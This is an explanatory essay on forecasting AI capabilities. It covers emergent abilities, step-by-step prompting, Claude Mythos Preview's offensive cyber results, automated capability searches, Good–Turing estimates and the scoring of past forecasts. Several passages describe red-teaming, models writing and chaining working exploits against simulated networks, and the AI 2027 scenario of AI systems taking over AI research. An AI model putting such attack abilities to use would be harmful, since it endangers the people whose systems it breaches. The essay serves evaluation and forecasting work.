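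OpenAI's researchers had already seen a weak form of in-context learning in GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. In 2019 they put pairs of English and French sentences in its prompts to show that they wanted a translation, and got poor but recognisable ones. They then suspected that larger models would make better use of examples, and designed the experiments in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, to test this.

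OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-3 to program, but its researchers later found that it could write simple programs from a description in English. In 2021 they wrote the HumanEval test to measure how well models could do this. Two years later, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most of that test from those of much smaller models. Programming became one of the best-forecast abilities in the field, but only after researchers had noticed it and written a test for it.

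Researchers outside OpenAI were surprised too. According to Quanta Magazine, computer scientists expected larger models to improve at known tasks, but not to handle so many new ones. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who helped compile a list of emergent abilities, knew of no earlier literature on language models doing such things.

The magazine's main example is a task from BIG-bench, which asks a model to name a film from a row of emoji. Small models gave nonsensical answers, while the most complex one correctly named *Finding Nemo*. This is less surprising than it looks, because whoever wrote the task had already imagined that a model might do it. But they could not have said how large the model would have to be.

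### Reasoning step by step

In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of an existing version of GPT-3 raised its score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. They had not changed the model's parameters, so it already had the ability. Earlier testers had missed it because they prompted the model for the answer straight away.

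This kind of surprise is a problem for anyone who forecasts from test scores. A developer who tested the model in the usual way and predicted a score of about 18 per cent would have seemed accurate until someone tried a different prompt.

Tests on smaller models would not have revealed the technique's value either. Wei and colleagues' results for LaMDA suggest that someone who tried it on a much smaller model would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the idea. Ganguli and colleagues argue more generally that many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large models, so small ones are a poor place to look for them.

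### The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners, mainly because of its computer security abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploited them. According to the paper, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and the abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

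However, Anthropic had assigned researchers to make an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and patching flaws, while deliberately avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. If later models had similar training, Mythos Preview's skill at attack grew out of deliberate work on a closely related skill. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A forecaster who knew about the defensive work would have had good reason to test for the offensive ability.

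The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had in fact been testing for cyber abilities since 2023. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The first two rows come from Carlini and colleagues, and the others from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

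| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known Firefox flaws, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of fully patched open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The average number of steps rose by about a third, while success on the all-or-nothing measures went from almost nonexistent to frequent. We would expect this when a task has many steps and a model gets better at each of them. Opus 4.6's two Firefox attacks were also a faint sign that the ability was coming.

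The timing was harder to predict. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Over a year, the earlier rate multiplies ability by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

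Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the error by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write attacks. It places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have expected such a model in about November 2026. This error is only about timing, though it is serious for anyone who has to secure a network.

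The evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code before its release, without specific instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the model, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching.

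Anthropic was most worried by the combination of two abilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then assemble them into a complete attack. The institute's test measures a similar ability, though its simulated networks have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. At first the model could not finish the institute's second network attack, "Cooling Tower". Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

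None of these cases gives much support to the idea that important abilities usually appear without warning, though programming in GPT-3 comes closest. But the cases are a biased sample because they can't include abilities that nobody has found yet.

### Searching a model that already exists

The oldest way to find abilities that nobody thought to test for is to let people experiment with a model. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful or unexpected. Red-teaming is open-ended when nobody gives the testers a list of tasks, and AI Dungeon's players did this kind of testing unintentionally.

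Anthropic's search for unknown flaws was partly open-ended. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top scores on existing benchmarks, and on known flaws the testers could not always tell whether the model had found the answer or remembered it. So they gave it a program and essentially asked it, in a short prompt, to find a security flaw. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The testers didn't need to know about a flaw beforehand, but they did have to decide to look for security flaws, so more runs would not have revealed an unexpected ability in a field like chemistry.

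Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to automate the choice of what to test for. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a sample of the tasks found so far, proposes a new one and writes code to run and score it. It then compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it if it is not interestingly different. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

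With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents a task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Human reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

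Those are the tasks on which a new ability would matter most. The groups also have familiar names, such as puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. A new task is not necessarily a new ability, and a model that invents tasks by recombining what people have written may overlook much of what people overlook. But the search was still producing new tasks when it ended, with about 20 per cent of proposals counting as new, compared with an average of 27 per cent over the whole run.

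### Estimating what the search has missed

Statisticians can estimate how much a search has missed using the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 to account for animal species that a survey had not yet found, and the original idea was Alan Turing's.

Suppose testers record 400 successes by a model and sort them by kind. Twenty kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates that 20/400, or 5 per cent, of further successes will be of kinds not seen in the first 400.

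Of the 400 successes, 20 were the only ones of their kind. If we pick one of the 400 at random and treat it as the last to occur, the chance that it was of a new kind is therefore 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. If later successes arise in the same way as earlier ones, the next one has almost the same chance of being new. With only 20 such cases, the true figure could easily be 3 or 7 per cent.

We can't work out the number of missing kinds from the 5 per cent alone, because it is a share of successes. There could be 50 unseen kinds that each make up 0.1 per cent of successes, or 5,000 that each make up 0.001 per cent. In either case, about 20 rare kinds would have turned up once. We could tell the cases apart by counting the kinds that turned up exactly twice, since we would expect about four rare ones in the first case and almost none in the second.

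Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined version that accounts for how many items appear once, twice, three times and so on. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But GPT-4o named more theorems that rarely appeared, which suggests that it had more left to name, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

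The researchers checked the method by using part of the answers to predict how many new theorems would appear in the rest, and the predictions were close. But these checks extrapolated by a factor of at most three, while the published totals required extrapolating by a factor of 100.

The totals also seem to be poor measures of what a model knows. The estimate is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. It seems much more likely that Claude kept repeating the same famous theorems than that the small Llama knew over six times as many. The estimates also rose when the prompt gave clearer instructions or asked for more theorems at a time. The method therefore estimates what a model would produce if someone repeated the same prompt many more times, and a different prompt could produce something very different.

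Naming theorems is also an unusually convenient test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can name a theorem without understanding it, and that even sorting proofs by technique would be hard to automate. For abilities in general, someone has to decide which successes count as different kinds, such as whether attacking a browser and attacking an operating system are one kind or two, and the estimate depends on that decision.

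### From the present model to the next one

All of these methods describe a model that people can already run. The Good–Turing estimate in particular assumes that future successes come from the same source as past ones, which is not true of a new model's successes. The 5 per cent therefore excludes anything the present model never succeeds at, even if a successor may soon be able to do it.

A search can still help with the next model because it shows forecasters what to measure. After finding an unexpected ability, a developer can write a test for it, run the test on smaller and older models, and look for a trend. Lu and colleagues did part of this when they gave the 1,330 tasks they had found with GPT-4o to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. Successes that occur only once or twice deserve particular attention, because a larger model may produce them often, as happened with the Firefox attacks.

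A forecaster might also predict the number of new abilities without naming them. Suppose a developer ran the same search on three successive models and found 30, 40 and 35 kinds of success that the previous model had never shown. A reasonable guess for the next model would be about 35 more. OpenAI expects lower losses to bring abilities it cannot name, which is a forecast of this sort, though without a number.

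The comparison would be fair only if every model got the same number of attempts and the same budget. Otherwise the developer could mistake a more expensive search for a more capable model. Epoch AI had this difficulty with the flaws that companies found using Mythos Preview. The developer would also have to keep the same scientist model throughout, because a better one would generate tasks that the old one had missed. And the developer couldn't tell from the count whether the next 35 abilities were harmless puzzles or included one that a government would want to know about in advance.

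## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

People can eventually check a forecast that names an ability, a test and a date. Turing made one in 1950, in the same paper as his reply to Lovelace. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was the computer.

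Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage are about 125 megabytes, and home computers had that much by 2000, as he had predicted. But no program could then do what he had predicted in an unrestricted conversation. In 2025, more than twenty years after the date he gave, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time in a five-minute test.

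### How to score a forecast

A forecasting question has to specify in advance which results will count. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best scores on four tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He accepted 69.6 per cent as the record on MATH for June 2023. In the discussion of his *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since scored 84.3 per cent with a tool that runs code. Someone who had helped collect the human results replied that people had taken the test without calculators, and that a program can solve many of the problems by trying a thousand values. Without a rule about tools, either score would have been defensible.

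Even a careful forecaster can make a prediction that is hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that no AI system would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought she had clearly been wrong, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability. The Brier score works here as it does for a model's answers, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80 per cent scores

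(0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 if the event happens, and

(0.8 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64 if it does not.

Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If you think an event is 80 per cent likely and say so, your expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If you claim to be certain, your expected score rises to 0.20.

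Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. For a quantity such as a test score, they can give a range, and their 90 per cent ranges should contain the result nine times in ten. Steinhardt thinks most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all questions of some kind come out "yes", a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by answering 50 per cent to each. It also helps to compare forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend.

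Counting hits is less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48 per cent would be excellent if the predictions had seemed unlikely to come true, and poor if the authors had been nearly sure of them.

### The record

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, and described the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on many subjects. FRI scored the first answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It also runs a standing panel, whose forecasts appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts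 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. The last set of forecasts comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

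In the table, "too low" means that AI progressed further or sooner than forecast. Figures for groups are medians or the group's combined estimate.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers pass Turing's five-minute test | About 2000 (Turing, 1950) | Not until the 2020s | Too high |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% (contest, 2021) | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% (contest, 2021) | About 68% | Too low |
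| Recognising deliberately altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% (contest, 2021) | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters, 2022); 8.6% (experts) | Yes | Too low |
| Cybench, security competition tasks, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% | Too low |
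| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, 2026 | 14% (FRI experts, 2025) | At least 33% | Too low |
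| Longest 80 per cent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (FRI experts, 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Still open |

The forecasts are not independent, because several concern the same few models and one new training method can make a group of forecasts too low at once.

### The jump on MATH

When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose more than sevenfold, far outside the range they had considered likely. The result came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters look much better.

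Carelessness doesn't explain the miss, because forecasters with a good record also expected slower progress. Steinhardt paid one such group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the score in 2026, and the score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have affected the MMLU forecasts. But Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought his MATH forecast would very probably have missed even without the limit.

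AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50 per cent on MATH by 2025, and someone told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He had no recorded predictions from other researchers, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

A reader suggested a better starting point, which was how quickly scores on other tests had risen after publication. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Forecasters who had looked up a few such cases could not have known that scores on MATH would also rise quickly, but they would have had good reason to give a much wider range.

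The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probabilities for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had listed ways models might improve on MATH, such as growing larger and making better use of written-out reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. Most contributed about as much as he expected, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. The combined forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

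Steinhardt acknowledges that two good forecasts are not much evidence. Some forecasters also had information that others lacked, and a jump that looks unpredictable to people outside a company may already be known inside it. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

### Superforecasters and experts

The FRI tournament produced the clearest comparison between generalist superforecasters and domain experts. For MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, while experts gave them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Across these three benchmarks and the Olympiad question, superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

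If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, these probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have done much better by saying 50 per cent each time. But we picked the questions knowing that AI did well on them, which makes any cautious forecaster look bad.

Across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate, weapons and disease, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

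Short-range accuracy was also no guide to whose long-range views to trust. The people who did best on the 38 questions were about as worried about human extinction by 2100 as those who did worst.

### Two forecasts from the FRI panel

In late 2025 the FRI's expert panel gave a median forecast of 14 per cent for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the panel had forecast.

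This sounds worse than it is, because the set had only 15 problems. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's article, the best models had each solved one problem when the panel was asked, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median forecast of 14 per cent corresponds to about two. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The problem set also changes over time, so GPT-5.2 might score lower on a later one. The forecast was still too low, since the question asked for the highest score, but the size of the error is uncertain.

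The panel forecast METR's time horizon in spring 2026, when the longest task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. Some of the panel may have known about this result when they answered, because the survey stayed open until 11 May.

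The panel expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between the start of the survey and the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019 for the 50 per cent horizon. If the panel had used the faster rate since 2023, it would have forecast nearly 6 hours. The experts seem to have either relied on the older trend or expected recent progress to slow.

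### Which errors ran low and which ran high

Most of the forecasts in the table were too low, which matches the results of other scorecards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. His own forecasts, from an essay that readers had accused of repeating company hype, were also too low. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly, because what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. For someone planning around those dates, waiting up to three times as long as promised is a larger error than he suggests.

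Errors in forecasting test scores may depend partly on where the scores started. Scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro were about 7 per cent when people made their forecasts, which were far too low. The score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 72 per cent, and two groups' forecasts were too high. We would expect these errors if scores follow an S-shaped curve and forecasters misjudge where it bends. FrontierMath is an exception, because the forecast was almost exactly right although the score started at 2 per cent. However, a new OpenAI model raised the score to 24 per cent around the time of the survey, which gave some respondents a much better starting point.

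Forecasters also misjudged what companies would publish. Some AI Digest respondents expected slow progress on Cybench because they thought developers would not want to publicize high scores on a hacking test. A forecast of the best published score is always partly a forecast of which scores developers will choose to publish.

Forecasts about society were wrong in both directions. AI Digest's respondents expected annualised revenue to be about half what it turned out to be. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

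Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a much better record on technology than on politics or culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots and models that write "notes to self" as they reason, and then agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Most of his political and cultural predictions did not hold up.

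Kokotajlo's essay also described an important new way of using models, written-out reasoning, before most researchers knew it would work. It became a standard prompting technique only in 2022. This shows that someone can name a future ability before there is a test for it, though one success picked out afterwards doesn't show that people can do this reliably.

### Whether AI 2027 is behind or ahead

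*AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over the work of AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. Its authors score it by its pace, meaning how fast events happen compared with the scenario. If an event predicted for ten months after publication happens at 15 months, the pace is two thirds.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario forecast. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had hardly changed by mid-2025, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

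The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent, but the preferred method averages over categories so that computation does not dominate.

They could score time horizons against two forecasts because their published graph contained an error. Progress was 66 per cent as fast as the published graph predicted, and 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's dates. The second figure is useful for judging the model, but a strict scorer would have to use the graph that readers saw.

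By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Progress may well have sped up, but the group had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. The one for SWE-bench Verified had been among its clearest misses, so the two estimates are not really comparable. The group's largest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It had also expected China to merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026, and saw no sign that this had happened.

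*AI 2027* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be making software research 1.9 times as fast. In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated the same speed-up in the company's test scores. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo said that the "intelligence explosion" seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

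Although the numbers match, the forecast was about the effect of AI assistance on research, while METR's figure covers faster progress from any cause. Surveys of researchers don't help much in separating AI's effect from other causes. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the company's progress had only about doubled.

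Later the same month, Naam reached the opposite conclusion from Mowshowitz, arguing that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can complete reliably. Both could be right, since models could improve quickly on tests while remaining unreliable at ordinary work. The data are poorest for the scenario's most important prediction, which is about the effect on research.

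### OpenAI's warnings about its own models

Developers know more than outsiders about their unfinished models, so their forecasts ought to be better. OpenAI has issued two prominent warnings that a model might cross one of the company's danger thresholds. In both cases, it later decided to treat a model as having crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made one of these forecasts, about biology, in February 2025. In a safety report on its research agent, deep research, it wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It called this threshold High and expected its models to cross it if the recent trend continued. In June it repeated the warning about its upcoming models. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, with the safeguards it had prepared for a High model.

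OpenAI said at the launch that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It therefore treated the forecast as fulfilled without confirming that it was. The evidence came mostly from tests of knowledge and problem-solving in biology. Finding out whether novices could produce a threat with the model's help would require a long trial with people.

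Outsiders had thought this less likely. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to High during 2025. According to Epoch AI, many of them argued that models would struggle to develop new threats. But under OpenAI's definition at the time, a model would also be rated High if it gave enough help to someone with only basic training.

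The respondents did better on two other ratings. They gave a 60 per cent chance to a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity and a 65 per cent chance to the same rise in autonomy, and both happened. Their average Brier score on the three questions was 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50 per cent each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April.

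The other warning was about Astra and cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and 25 days later the company declared that it had. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, defined Critical to include finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI already had a version of the model to test, so the warning was closer to an early measurement than to its forecasts for GPT-4, which it made from much smaller models. The warning also cannot be scored, because "cannot rule out" is consistent with any probability above zero. A forecast of 10 per cent would have had a Brier score of 0.81, and one of 70 per cent would have had 0.09.

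A vague warning can be enough to act on. If releasing an unprotected Critical model would do 50 times as much harm as a few weeks' delay, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent. But a company that issued warnings at 2 per cent would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and people would need to know this to interpret its next warning. Two warnings are far too few to estimate OpenAI's false alarm rate. OpenAI itself also decided whether each model had reached the threshold, so the outcomes were less independent of the forecasts than in Steinhardt's contest.

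### Rules that require advance estimates

Safety frameworks often depend on forecasts without requiring numerical ones. OpenAI's rule on protecting Critical models during development, for example, works only if someone judges how capable an unfinished model will become. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "alert thresholds", scores low enough to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. They are supposed to allow for progress between rounds of testing.

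Anthropic's October 2024 policy more explicitly required staff to make informal forecasts of whether further training and better elicitation would improve test results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which now includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already crossed it, judging from METR's report. A threshold on the rate of progress is especially hard to apply in time because measuring the rate takes months of results.

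The European Union's AI Act requires a simpler forecast. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computation before a training run starts, so they can easily predict whether they will pass the threshold, but the amount of computation indicates the model's scale, not which abilities it will have.

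Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety and security chapter must define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

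These estimates go into a document for the EU's AI Office, and companies don't always have to publish even a summary of it. The Office could score the estimates as they come due, but only if companies make them precise enough, for example by writing "a 70 per cent chance by the end of October" instead of "in the near future".
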